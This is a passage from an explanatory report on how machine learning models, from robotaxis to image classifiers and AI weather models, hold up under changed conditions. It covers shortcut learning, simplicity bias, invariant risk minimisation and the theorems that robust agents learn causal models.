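| 5 | 10% | 65 | 12.5% | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The expected accident rate fell in every condition, as it should after accident-free driving. But the vehicles met the most dangerous condition much more often than expected, so its share in the forecast more than doubled. This raised the overall expected rate from 2.29 to 2.45 accidents per 1,000 miles. With the original shares it would have fallen to 1.95, so the increase comes entirely from the new estimate of how often each condition occurs.

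Popov also calculated that confidence in a true rate of at most three accidents per 1,000 miles fell from 82% before the driving to 76% afterwards. Under a model with a single failure rate, confidence rose from the same 82% to 91%. Conservative Bayesian inference with a single rate gave 93%. Its conservative assumptions apply only to the value of that rate, because the method doesn't represent a change in conditions.

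The result assumes, among other things, that the 500 miles are a fair sample of future driving. The prior for the mix carries only as much weight as 100 miles of observation, so the new miles largely replace it. If the company had sent its vehicles to difficult roads on purpose, these miles would be good evidence about the accident rate there but no evidence that customers will drive there more often. The company should then keep the old shares, which would improve the forecast.

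Popov also assumes that, within each condition, one mile's outcome doesn't affect the next, and that learning about the accident rate in one condition reveals nothing about the others. The second assumption is probably too strict, because one fault can cause accidents in both rain and sunshine. The single-rate model goes to the opposite extreme and, as Popov explains, in effect treats each mile as if the vehicle had driven it in every condition at once. Probably some but not all of the evidence from easy miles carries over to hard ones, though nobody knows how much. Popov looked for real accident data to test a version of the method, but found none detailed enough in databases from the United States, Britain and Germany.

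### Robotaxis in new cities and new weather

Driverless taxis now provide some real evidence of how well a record carries over. Waymo, the company with the most published data, reports 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its rates of crashes with any reported injury, and its estimates for human drivers on similar streets, are:

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Human estimate |
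|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 |

Austin and Atlanta are the newest of these areas. Austin's rate is the lowest of the five, and Atlanta's is within the range of the three older areas. This is good evidence that the vehicles' ability to avoid injury crashes carried over to new streets, but the figures for the newer areas are less precise. Atlanta's rate corresponds to only about seven crashes, so the true rate could plausibly be between 0.3 and 1.7.

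It takes far more miles to compare rates of rarer events. Waymo reports no crashes with serious injuries in Atlanta, but at the human rate of 0.22 per million miles we would expect only about two over this distance, with a 15% chance of none. The Atlanta record alone therefore can't show that the vehicles cause fewer serious injuries than people do. An assessor has to rely partly on the record from other cities, and Salako and colleagues try to justify this kind of carry-over.

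Independent researchers found a less even pattern in earlier data. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation, covers crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a person would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco. In Austin, where limited operation began in 2024, it was 4% above, but the sample was small, so the difference may be due to chance.

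Waymo updates its software and decides when and where to expand, so none of this tests an unchanged system in randomly chosen conditions. It also treats some weather as outside its existing record. In *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), Waymo lists rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures among the conditions its vehicles could already handle, but says it was still developing and validating the system for snowier weather.

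A long record in one city doesn't cover all of that city's weather. On 18 November 2026, Waymo paused its service in San Francisco during a storm because several vehicles could not get through flooded streets and had caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The Bay Area was one of the regions where Waymo had driven the most miles, but few of those miles can have been on flooded streets. A stranded vehicle also isn't counted as an injury crash, so a good crash record is no evidence that vehicles won't get stuck.

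Other problems have appeared as the service has grown. In June 2026, nearly 4,000 robotaxis were recalled after some drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes vehicles in 15 American cities that keep encountering situations they have no scripted response for. These reports don't give failure rates, and a larger fleet will encounter more unusual situations even if each vehicle is as safe as before.

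Hawkins (2026), in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles*, reports that some problems persisted after a software fix. An assessor who wants to treat such a fix as an unconditional improvement, so that the earlier miles still count as evidence of safety, needs to know how often previous fixes have made the vehicles less safe.

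## Does compression favour shortcuts or lasting causes?

A model's good record carries over to new conditions only if the model relies on something that still holds there. The forecaster's rules "high when the factory works" and "high when the schools are open" were equally short and equally accurate until the factory moved its work to school holidays. If demand is high because the factory's machines use a lot of electricity, the factory rule still works after the move, since it relies on a cause of high demand. The schools rule fails because it was accurate only while the factory happened to work when the schools were open.

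Researchers disagree about whether a preference for simple models favours shortcuts or lasting causes. Some argue that it makes models fragile, because the simplest pattern in the training data is often a coincidental link, such as one with the school calendar. Others argue that it favours causes, because coincidences differ from place to place, so a model that relies on them needs a growing list of corrections.

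### Shortcut learning

A shortcut is a feature that predicts well in the training environment but is not tied to the outcome's causes. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects cases in which neural networks relied on one. A network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from other hospitals. It had learnt to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. Other networks recognised cows on grass but not on a beach. Animals take shortcuts too, as when rats in a maze seemed to tell the colours of the walls apart but were using the smell of the paint.

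Geirhos and colleagues also trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The object's shape, its location and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) were each enough to tell these pictures apart perfectly. The network learnt to use location, and its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing when the objects appeared elsewhere.

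Testing on more pictures from the same source could not have revealed the problem, because all three rules would have passed. A person would choose shape, but nothing in the training pictures makes shape the right answer. The network's design also affects which rule it learns. A convolutional network, which applies the same calculation at every position in a picture, could not have learnt this location rule.

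Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove a shortcut either, because most of the cows in a collection ten times as large will still be on grass.

### An easy feature and a harder one

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested how strongly networks prefer an easy feature when a harder one is also available. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. One class always combined a 0 with a car, and the other a 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class, but the digit was much easier to learn. A network that saw only the photographs still classified 95.4% of them correctly.

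Four standard networks learnt to classify the joined images with 100% accuracy. When Shah and colleagues shuffled only the digits among the test images, the networks told the classes apart no better than chance. When the researchers shuffled only the photographs, the networks' predictions and confidence stayed the same. An operator who relies on low confidence to detect changed conditions would therefore get no warning when the photograph contradicts the digit.

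In this experiment the digit was also the more accurate feature, so relying on it was reasonable as long as nothing changed. Relying on the easy feature is harder to justify in another of their experiments, where each case was a list of 50 numbers that contained one easy feature and many harder ones. A single cut-off on the easy feature could classify 95% of cases correctly. Each harder feature could classify every case correctly, but this took six cut-offs because the classes alternated across seven bands.

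Networks that received only the harder features reached 100% accuracy on new cases from the same source as the training data. When the easy feature was also available, networks relied on it alone and reached only 94 to 95%.

A preference for short descriptions can't explain this result. The easy feature gives no information about the class in 10% of cases, and each of those takes one more bit to encode, an average of 0.1 bits per case. The harder rule needs five extra cut-offs, which take 50 bits at ten bits each. Under the two-part code, the harder rule gives the shorter total after 500 cases, and networks usually train on thousands. The networks instead learned what training finds first, a tendency researchers call "simplicity bias".

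Shah and colleagues tried two common remedies on these data, combining several independently trained networks and training on inputs altered to cause errors. In both cases the networks still ignored all the harder features. Shah and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer will rely on the easy feature in a simplified version of the problem.

They built these data sets to contain features that differ greatly in difficulty, and only conjecture that the same happens more widely. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because "feature" had no general definition. They provide a definition and show that networks with one hidden layer have a simplicity bias.

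All these networks are much smaller than the language models of 2026 and trained on far less varied data. The experiments show that training can leave a better feature unused, but not how often this happens in current models. Language models' mistakes on altered brainteasers do, however, look like the result of shortcuts based on familiar wording.

### Rare cases and pruning

A different weakness of deliberate compression is that it removes rare cases first. Suppose an exception takes 20 bits to write down and saves 2 bits each time it applies, so it takes ten uses to recover those 20 bits. That means ten weeks for a weekly market but ten years for an annual fair, so a forecaster with a few years of data would keep the exception for the market and drop the one for the fair.

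Researchers who pruned image classifiers also found that they could remove most of the parameters with little effect on average accuracy. The accuracy they did lose was mainly on a few classes and on unusual images. Some of those images were blurred or wrongly labelled, so not all of the lost accuracy was worth keeping.

An average score can hide such damage. If pruning reduces accuracy from 80% to 40% on a kind of case that makes up 0.5% of the test data, overall accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points. The loss would grow to 8 points if these cases later made up 20% of the data.

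*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a bias towards simplicity can harm some groups even when the training data are balanced across groups and contain no obvious shortcut. The harm arises because one group's cases are more complex for the model than another's.

### The exception tax

Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, argue that compression favours lasting relations once the data come from enough different environments. A model that relies on a shortcut makes errors wherever the shortcut fails, unless it stores a correction for each such environment. They call this growing burden the "exception tax".

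Suppose the forecaster no longer has direct records of when factories are running. It takes 100 bits to state a rule based on school calendars, and 400 bits to state one that uses early-morning meter readings to infer whether a factory is running. In towns where factories follow a different calendar from schools, the school rule needs a correction of 60 bits, while the factory rule needs none.

| Towns where the schools rule fails | Schools rule with corrections | Factory rule |
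|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 bits | 400 bits |
| 3 | 280 bits | 400 bits |
| 5 | 400 bits | 400 bits |
| 6 | 460 bits | 400 bits |
| 10 | 700 bits | 400 bits |

The two are equal after five failing towns, and the factory rule is shorter from the sixth. In general, the number of failing environments at which they are equal is

E* = (L_inv − L₀)/c,

where L_inv is the length of the lasting rule, L₀ the length of the shortcut and c the length of each correction.

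If the forecaster stores no corrections, the errors add up. Suppose the schools rule is wrong on 10% of days and nothing in her records indicates which. Encoding the outcomes then takes about 0.47 extra bits a day. If the factory rule makes no errors, the daily saving offsets its extra 300 bits after about 640 days.

The formula for E* assumes that the corrections have nothing in common. If factories in all the failing towns followed the same unusual calendar, the forecaster could write that calendar once, in 60 bits, and then name each town in about 6 bits. The schools rule would then remain shorter until 40 of the 50 towns had failed. Dittrich and Kinne acknowledge that corrections with a shared pattern can delay the crossing point for a long time.

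Part of their mathematical result follows almost directly from the setup. They compare models that can use the lasting feature with models that can't, in environments where the shortcut keeps reversing, so the models without the lasting feature must do worse in the long run. A real learner is less certain to switch from the shortcut to the lasting feature. A two-part code uses the shorter description by definition, but the networks that Shah and colleagues trained did not use the better feature, although they had ample data and capacity to learn it.

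Dittrich and Kinne report no experiments of their own. They cite existing evidence, such as the finding that networks trained to recognise objects develop internal activity that predicts activity in a monkey's visual cortex. They take this as a sign that brains and networks are under the same pressure to compress, but acknowledge that similar images and tasks could also explain the finding.

Dittrich and Kinne make testable predictions. Models that rely on shortcuts should accumulate extra bits in proportion to the number of environments, while models that use lasting relations should accumulate them more slowly. Among models trained for the same task, those that compress more efficiently should perform better when conditions change. Dittrich and Kinne say that a correlation below 0.2 across at least 50 models would count against their view. They also predict that training language models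 on human ratings will make them perform worse under new conditions, because raters represent a narrow range of environments.

The theory's account of network size is harder to refute, because opposite results would both fit it. According to Dittrich and Kinne, a larger network may keep its shortcuts for longer, because it can make corrections easily, or may give them up sooner, because it can represent the lasting relation more easily.

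### Why the training environments matter

The exception tax is consistent with the evidence for shortcuts because it applies only to failures that occur in the training data. In Shah and colleagues' images, every 0 appeared with a car, so relying on the digit alone produced no errors to correct.

The pneumonia network's shortcut is one that more varied data could correct. With only a few hospitals in the training data, a model can store one infection rate for each, which takes very little space. With thousands of hospitals, the list would be much longer, and learning what pneumonia looks like would be a better use of space. The number of hospitals matters less than how much they differ, because a thousand hospitals with the same infection rate would share a single entry.

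The right feature also has to vary. If the forecaster adds 40 towns with different climates but the same school and factory calendars, she will learn more about temperature and nothing about whether schools or factories raise demand.

### Looking for relations that stay the same

A relation between inputs and outcome is invariant if it stays the same across environments. Someone with data from several environments can look for such relations directly instead of relying on compression to favour them. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed the best-known method, invariant risk minimisation, in 2019.

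Suppose the forecaster has equally long records from two towns and can use only one feature. The schools rule is right on 90% of days in the first town and 80% in the second. The factory rule is right on 75% of days in both. Ordinary training pools the records and selects the schools rule, which is right on 85% of days overall. In a third town, where the factory does most of its work in the school holidays, the schools rule is right on 10% of days, while the factory rule is still right on 75%.

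Invariant risk minimisation searches for features for which the same prediction rule is best in every training environment. The schools feature doesn't qualify, because a forecast based on it should be 90% confident in the first town and 80% confident in the second. The factory feature does, because a forecast based on it should be 75% confident in both towns.

In practice, the method adds a penalty to the training loss and minimises

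Σ (Rₑ + c·gₑ²),

summed over the environments. Rₑ is the loss in environment e, and c sets the strength of the penalty. The term gₑ measures how quickly the loss there would change if the model became slightly more confident in all its forecasts. With the schools feature and a confidence of 85%, more confidence would reduce the loss in the first town and increase it in the second, so both terms are above zero. With the factory feature and a confidence of 75%, both are zero.

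The method works well on small problems built like this one, but it has done poorly in careful comparisons. Two of its four inventors later tested it and several similar methods on a range of image collections, using the same kind of network and equal tuning effort for each method. On average, it did no better than ordinary training on the pooled data.

One reason is that the penalty can only exclude relations that change between the training environments. If the schools rule had been right on 90% of days in both towns, it would have passed the test and beaten the factory rule. Tuning is also difficult, because the best value of c depends on the new environment, and there are no data from it yet. Ordinary training benefits from variety too. If the forecaster pools ten towns in which the schools rule is right on 60% of days on average, ordinary training will select the factory rule without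 any penalty.

An invariant relation need not be causal, either. Dittrich and Kinne give the example of a hidden common cause that links two things in the same way in every observed environment. Cameras and labelling habits can also leave the same traces in every data set. Such relations predict well until something breaks the link. To find out whether a relation is causal, someone usually has to intervene, for example by closing the factory on a school day and seeing what happens to demand.

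### Must a robust agent have learnt a causal model?

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, conclude that an agent that copes well with many changes must have learned a causal model, however it was trained. A causal model states which variables directly cause which others and gives the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. We can use it to calculate the effect of an intervention, a change that someone imposes from outside.

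In the theorem, the agent makes a decision knowing which intervention has taken place. Its regret is how far its average result falls short of the best average possible in the changed environment. If the regret is at most δ for every intervention in a large set, someone who knows the agent's goal and sees only its decisions can reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences the result. The model is exact if δ is zero, and for small δ its errors grow in proportion to δ.

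A small example shows how decisions can reveal causes. Each evening, an agent decides whether to book a reserve generator for the next day. Booking costs 1 unit, and high demand without a reserve costs 4, so the agent should book whenever the chance of high demand is above 25%. We want to find out what the agent knows about factories and demand.

1. We tell the agent that someone will force the factory to work with probability r, and will otherwise force demand to be low. As we raise r from zero, it starts booking when r reaches 0.357. At that point the chance of high demand must be 25%, so the chance when the factory works is 0.25/0.357, or 70%.
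2. We now tell it that the factory will be forced to work with probability q and to close otherwise. It starts booking at q = 0.25. Since 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × b must equal 25%, the chance b of high demand when the factory is closed is 10%.
3. We repeat the second step and add that someone will force the schools to open, or to close. The switching point stays at 0.25, so opening or closing the schools has no effect on demand.

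An agent that relied on the schools rule would fail the third step. It would change its decision when the schools open or close, and its regret would be high.

If the agent is allowed a regret of up to 0.1 units, it can switch when the chance of high demand is between 22.5% and 27.5%. Our estimate of 70% could then come out anywhere between 64% and 78%. With a margin of error this wide, the reconstructed model may leave out weak causal effects.

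The theorem rests on several conditions:

- The agent's decision must not change the part of the environment that determines the result. Booking a generator does not affect demand, but many other decisions do affect what they are about.
- The best decision must depend on the environment. If booking were always right, the agent's decisions would reveal nothing.
- Regret must be low for interventions on every relevant variable, including random mixtures of interventions.
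- A few finely balanced environments are exceptions, for example where a variable changes how widely the result varies but not its average.

Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to work out decisions with low regret. Having such a model and being able to make low-regret decisions are therefore equivalent under these conditions.

The theorem does not guarantee that training will produce such an agent. Records of two variables, however long, usually can't show which causes the other. If an agent needs to know the causal direction to cope with a change, no training method can teach it that from those records without added assumptions or data from interventions. The earlier impossibility theorems for learning from one environment have similar consequences.

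The third condition is the hardest to meet, because real agents cope with some changes and fail under others. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer changes to have learnt part of the causal model, but their theorem does not establish how much.

### Extensions and objections

Later work has removed some of the conditions. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved a version of the result for agents whose actions affect their environment, such as a robot that moves around a factory and handles its products.

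Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replaced the changes in the environment with a range of goals. Their agent can pursue goals with up to n steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They ask it to choose between two bets, for example that an action will have a certain effect at most k times in n attempts, or more than k times. The value of k at which it changes its bet reveals how likely it takes the effect to be. If the true probability is P, the estimate is off by at most

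√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

When an effect has a 50% chance of occurring and the task has 101 steps, the error is at most 0.08 for δ = 0.2 and at most 0.1 for δ = 0.5. So an agent that often fails at long tasks must still have an accurate model, though an agent that pursues only immediate results need not have one.

This result assumes that the environment's probabilities never change. It shows that a capable agent has a good model of one environment, but that model may be wrong in another.

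*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires the agent to have low regret only on average and allows it to act partly at random. Nayebi shows that when the agent can't observe everything, its memory must distinguish situations that call for clearly different predictions. We can infer from the agent's decisions what its actions would lead to, but generally not what would have happened on a past occasion if it had acted differently.

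The most common complaint about the original theorem is that it assumes the agent is told what has changed. The essay *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* calls this unnatural, since real agents have to find out through their senses. One of the theorem's two authors replied that coping with an unknown change is strictly harder than coping with a known one, so an agent that manages it must also have learnt a causal model. The reply is correct, but fewer real agents will then meet the theorem's conditions. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that are not told what has changed and see only their own history, so whatever they know about the current environment has to be in their memory.

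The essay's other objection is that the theorem concerns behaviour and not what happens inside the agent. An observer can reconstruct a causal model from the decisions, but the agent may not use anything like it to make them. In principle, the agent could look up each decision in an enormous table.

When many changes are possible, such a table is unlikely because it takes so many bits to describe. The forecaster records 16 yes-or-no facts each day. Someone could leave each fact alone, force it to be true or force it to be false, which gives 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, combinations. A table with one bit for each combination takes about 43 million bits, while a causal model takes roughly 1,500 if each fact has at most three direct causes. An agent with limited memory that does well under all these combinations must use something much shorter than the table, though not necessarily the causal model.

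*Math for AI safety* (2026) lists reconstructing such models from real agents as an open problem, even for small systems of yes-or-no variables. It suggests starting with two variables and measuring how much accuracy drops when the observer sees only a limited sample of decisions.

Experiments also suggest that knowing the causal structure in advance helps only sometimes. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compares models given a correct map of what affects what against models trained on matched data without one. Both kinds made equally large errors in new conditions when they could observe the whole environment, but the map kept errors from spreading when they could observe only part of it.

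## Do models with better records hold up better under real shifts?

The theorems about robust agents assume an agent that already copes with changes. But someone choosing between real models usually knows only how accurate each one is in familiar conditions. Researchers have run hundreds or thousands of models on both old and new data to test whether this accuracy helps predict how well a model copes with change.

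### Rebuilt test sets

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used to compare image classifiers for almost ten years. They tried to change as little as possible. They took new photographs from the original sources, 2,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, and followed the original instructions for choosing and labelling them.

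Every model did worse on the new photographs. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance can't explain this, because the sampling error for 10,000 photographs is only about one percentage point.

One possible explanation was that years of tuning had fitted the models to the old test photographs. In that case, improvements on the old photographs should have brought smaller and smaller improvements on the new ones. They brought larger ones. On CIFAR-10, a model's new accuracy in percent was close to

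1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7,

so a rise from 90% to 95% on the old photographs went with a rise from about 79% to 88% on the new ones. On ImageNet the slope was 1.11. The ranking of the models hardly changed on either collection.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest of their candidate photographs for ImageNet, the models recovered almost all of their original accuracy. The old test results therefore overstated how well the models would do on new photographs, but correctly showed which models were better.

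### A nearly straight line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same regularity under larger changes. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks. In one task, models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 had to classify images from 2016 to 2018. In another, models had to recognise animals in photographs from automatic cameras at new locations.

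The researchers plotted each model's accuracy in the new setting against its accuracy in the old one. They rescaled both axes to standard deviations on the normal curve, so an accuracy of 50% became 0, 84% became 1 and 97.7% became 2. On this scale, the points often lay close to a straight line. If the line passes through zero with a slope of 0.7, for example, a model with 84% accuracy in the old setting has 76% in the new one, and a model with 97.7% has 92%.

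The table shows how much of the variation in new accuracy the line accounted for:

| Change | Models | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set | 1,060 | 99.7% |
| Artificial fog added to CIFAR-10 | 790 | 99.0% |
| Later satellite images | 162 | 98.4% |
| New camera locations, models first trained on ImageNet | 66 | 88.1% |
| New camera locations, models trained only on this task | 63 | 53.6% |

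For CIFAR-10 and several other tasks, Miller and colleagues also varied the models' settings, the length of training and the amount of training data from the same source. These changes moved the models along the line but didn't lift them above it.

The bounds based on the distance between two environments don't predict such a line, because they limit how far accuracy can fall but allow any ranking of the models within that limit. Miller and colleagues explain the line in a simple mathematical case, where a model multiplies each of d input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. The change in the environment brings the two classes closer together or spreads each class out more, and moves all the cases in a random direction. When d is large, a random direction is almost at right angles to any weights chosen beforehand, so this movement hardly favours one model over another. Deviations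 from the line shrink in proportion to 1/√d.

This explanation holds only if the direction of the change is unrelated to what the models have learnt. Miller and colleagues point out that the line can disappear if an opponent who knows the models chooses the change. A change could also have this effect by chance, if it affected a feature that many models rely on.

### When the line disappears or reverses

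The line did disappear for one medical task, detecting tumours in images of breast cancer tissue from several hospitals. Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently, so images from a new hospital look different. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one.

Teney, Oh and colleagues examined the same tissue images more closely in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022). They took ten trained networks and retrained the last layer of each with ten random seeds, for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. They also trained about 24,000 more with a method that makes copies of a model rely on different features.

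For nearly all of the ten networks, extra passes increased accuracy at the familiar hospitals and reduced it at the new one. The trade-off was easier to see among the more varied models. In some cases, both accuracies rose at first, but after a certain point further gains at the familiar hospitals came with losses at the new one. Teney and colleagues also found inverse relations, to varying degrees, in four of five other data sets.

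Earlier studies could easily have missed this inverse relation. It was no longer visible when Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinarily trained models with ten passes and plotted all ten networks together. Studies can also miss it if they discard models with less than the best accuracy in the old setting, because those models may include the best ones for the new setting. Teney and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate how common such reversals are.

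Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the relation. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed this with satellite images. The researchers created an artificial link between the region and the correct label, added errors to the labels with a probability of one half, and trained more than 400 networks. Among networks that had memorised all the labels, including the wrong ones, higher accuracy in the old setting went with lower accuracy in the new one. The two accuracies rose together when there were no wrong labels and, though less closely, when the labels contained errors but the networks had not memorised them all.

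To memorise a wrong label, a network has to use irrelevant details that distinguish the mislabelled example from similar ones. Each detail has only a small effect, but a new environment can change many of them at once. Sanyal and colleagues proved for a simple type of model that, under certain conditions, errors in the new setting become almost certain as the number of such details grows. In their simulations, where the share of wrong labels was fixed, larger training sets contained more wrong labels, and accuracy in the new setting fell even as accuracy in the old one rose.

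A preference for short descriptions should help here, because building random labelling errors into the model doesn't shorten the two-part code.

### Small shifts and changed relations

In these exceptions, a feature helps predict the outcome in the old setting but misleads in the new one. For example, the forecaster's schools rule was right on 85% of days in her first two towns but only 10% in the third, while the factory rule was right on 75% of days in all three.

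Suppose several models each follow the schools rule on some randomly chosen days and the factory rule on the rest. One that uses the schools rule half the time has 80% accuracy in the old towns and 42.5% in the new one. Across these models, accuracy in the new town falls by 6.5 percentage points for each point gained in the old towns, so the model with the best record will do worst in the new town.

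Teney and colleagues order the possible relationships between old and new accuracy by the size of the change. With the mildest changes, such as rebuilt test sets, the two rise together. As more features become misleading, old accuracy stops predicting new accuracy, or higher old accuracy goes with lower new accuracy. In extreme cases every model does badly. They call this ordering informal, and size is clearly not the only factor, since old and new accuracy still rose together along a line for satellite images taken years later, but a difference in laboratory methods was enough to remove that relationship.

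The straight line is therefore good evidence about changes that make cases somewhat harder or alter how often each kind occurs, provided the features that models use still relate to the outcome in the same way. It is poor evidence about changes in that relation. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that the line is so common in popular tests because those tests leave out changes that would make shortcuts harmful.

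For a slightly colder winter, the forecaster should normally choose the formula with the best record. If many households are about to install heat pumps, she can't tell from the record which formula will do best, because it only covers days before the change.

### More varied training data

More data from the same source usually leaves a model on the same line, but different data can move it to another. Miller and colleagues found that, on the animal photographs, models first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained only on the task. On satellite images, training on ImageNet first improved accuracy in both settings but left the models on the same line as those trained only on the task. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied camera angles help with new camera positions on the ground but not with satellite images, which are always taken from above.

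Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, found that training data matter in a similar way for language models. They used more than 6,000 saved copies of models at different stages of training, and compared each one's loss on one collection of text with its loss on other texts and on test questions. Copies trained on the same data followed a common curve,

L_new ≈ K × (L_old − E_old)^κ + E_new,

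where E_old and E_new are the lowest losses a model trained on those data could reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the training text moved the curve substantially. Model size had little or no effect, and even replacing a Transformer with Mamba, a very different design, made only a slight difference.

If two models learnt from the same text and reached the same loss, we should therefore expect them to do about equally well on other tasks, whatever their design. This is weaker evidence about changes that make a useful feature misleading, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared existing collections of text and didn't create such a change. The two main models they trained also had only about 420 million parameters each, though they trained other sizes too and used models that others had trained.

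Similarity between the new cases and the training data can't explain everything either. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* reports that this similarity has only a limited effect once models have trained further on several related data sets.

Training in more varied conditions can also raise accuracy in some settings and lower it in others. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) tested driving models trained in one, two or three sets of conditions. Adding a second set raised accuracy in one unfamiliar urban setting from 60.6% to 70.1%, but lowered it in the original conditions from 100% to 98.3%. Adding a third reduced accuracy in another unfamiliar setting from 99.4% to 94.1%. The paper suggests that fitting several kinds of conditions forces compromises in a model of limited size.

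Operators also need to know when a model's input is unfamiliar. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 methods of detecting unfamiliar images on 56 networks that had the same design but were trained differently. A network's accuracy on familiar images didn't reliably predict how well unfamiliar ones could be detected.

### Taxi routes with detours

Models with equally good records can perform very differently once something goes wrong. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed this with taxi directions in Manhattan.

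The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets between them. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns. One Transformer trained on 2.9 million shortest routes. A second, larger one trained on 31 million routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic. A third, the same size as the second, trained on 91 million random walks through the city. For new pairs of start and destination, between 96% and 99% of the models' routes were valid. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time.

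Vafa and colleagues then introduced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a randomly chosen legal turn, always making sure that the destination could still be reached. No street closed and the map stayed the same. The table shows the percentage of valid routes:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
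| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest with simulated traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest training routes averaged about 40 turns. If each turn has a 1% chance of a detour, about a third of such routes contain at least one. Nearly a third of the first model's routes failed, so a single detour was probably enough to make most journeys fail. A model trained only on shortest routes has no examples of what to do after a wrong turn, while random walks include many turns that lead away from the destination.

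The model trained on random walks also had the most data, but that can't be the whole explanation. The model with simulated traffic was much larger and had ten times as many routes as the smaller model, yet it handled detours no better. The same researchers found a similar contrast in the board game Othello. A model trained on artificial games played almost perfectly after forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

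Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from each model's directions and concluded that none of the models had recovered the true map. Even the map from the random-walk model contained streets that ran in impossible directions or crossed over others.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the models' internal activity and came to a different conclusion about the one trained on random walks. From that model's activity, they could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy, compared with 12.7% for the model trained on shortest routes. When they changed the random-walk model's activity to represent a different intersection, it usually chose the correct next turn from there, so it was using this information.

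According to Beckmann and colleagues, the random-walk model has a good map but sometimes loses track of its position. Its representations of different intersections overlap, and the signal for the current one weakens when the model is far into a long journey but still far from the destination. Such cases made up 0.1% of positions in ordinary journeys but 5.4% in a test with distant destinations. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move, the share of successful journeys in a severe detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

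This weakens the original conclusion for the random-walk model but supports it for the models trained on shortest routes. In both studies, the streets and the legal turns at each intersection stayed the same. The models failed because they were given unfamiliar sequences of turns, so a change in the inputs alone can make an excellent record misleading.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

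Weather forecasting provides a similar test with real data. Traditional models use the laws of physics to calculate how the weather will develop, while AI models learn from decades of past weather. The laws of physics still hold in an unusually strong storm, but an AI model's training data may not include a storm that strong.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) deliberately created this situation in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained several versions of the AI model FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015. One version received all the data. For another, they removed every tropical cyclone in categories 3 to 5, the three strongest on a five-point scale. For the others, they removed these storms only from the North Atlantic or only from the western Pacific. They then tested all the versions on category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

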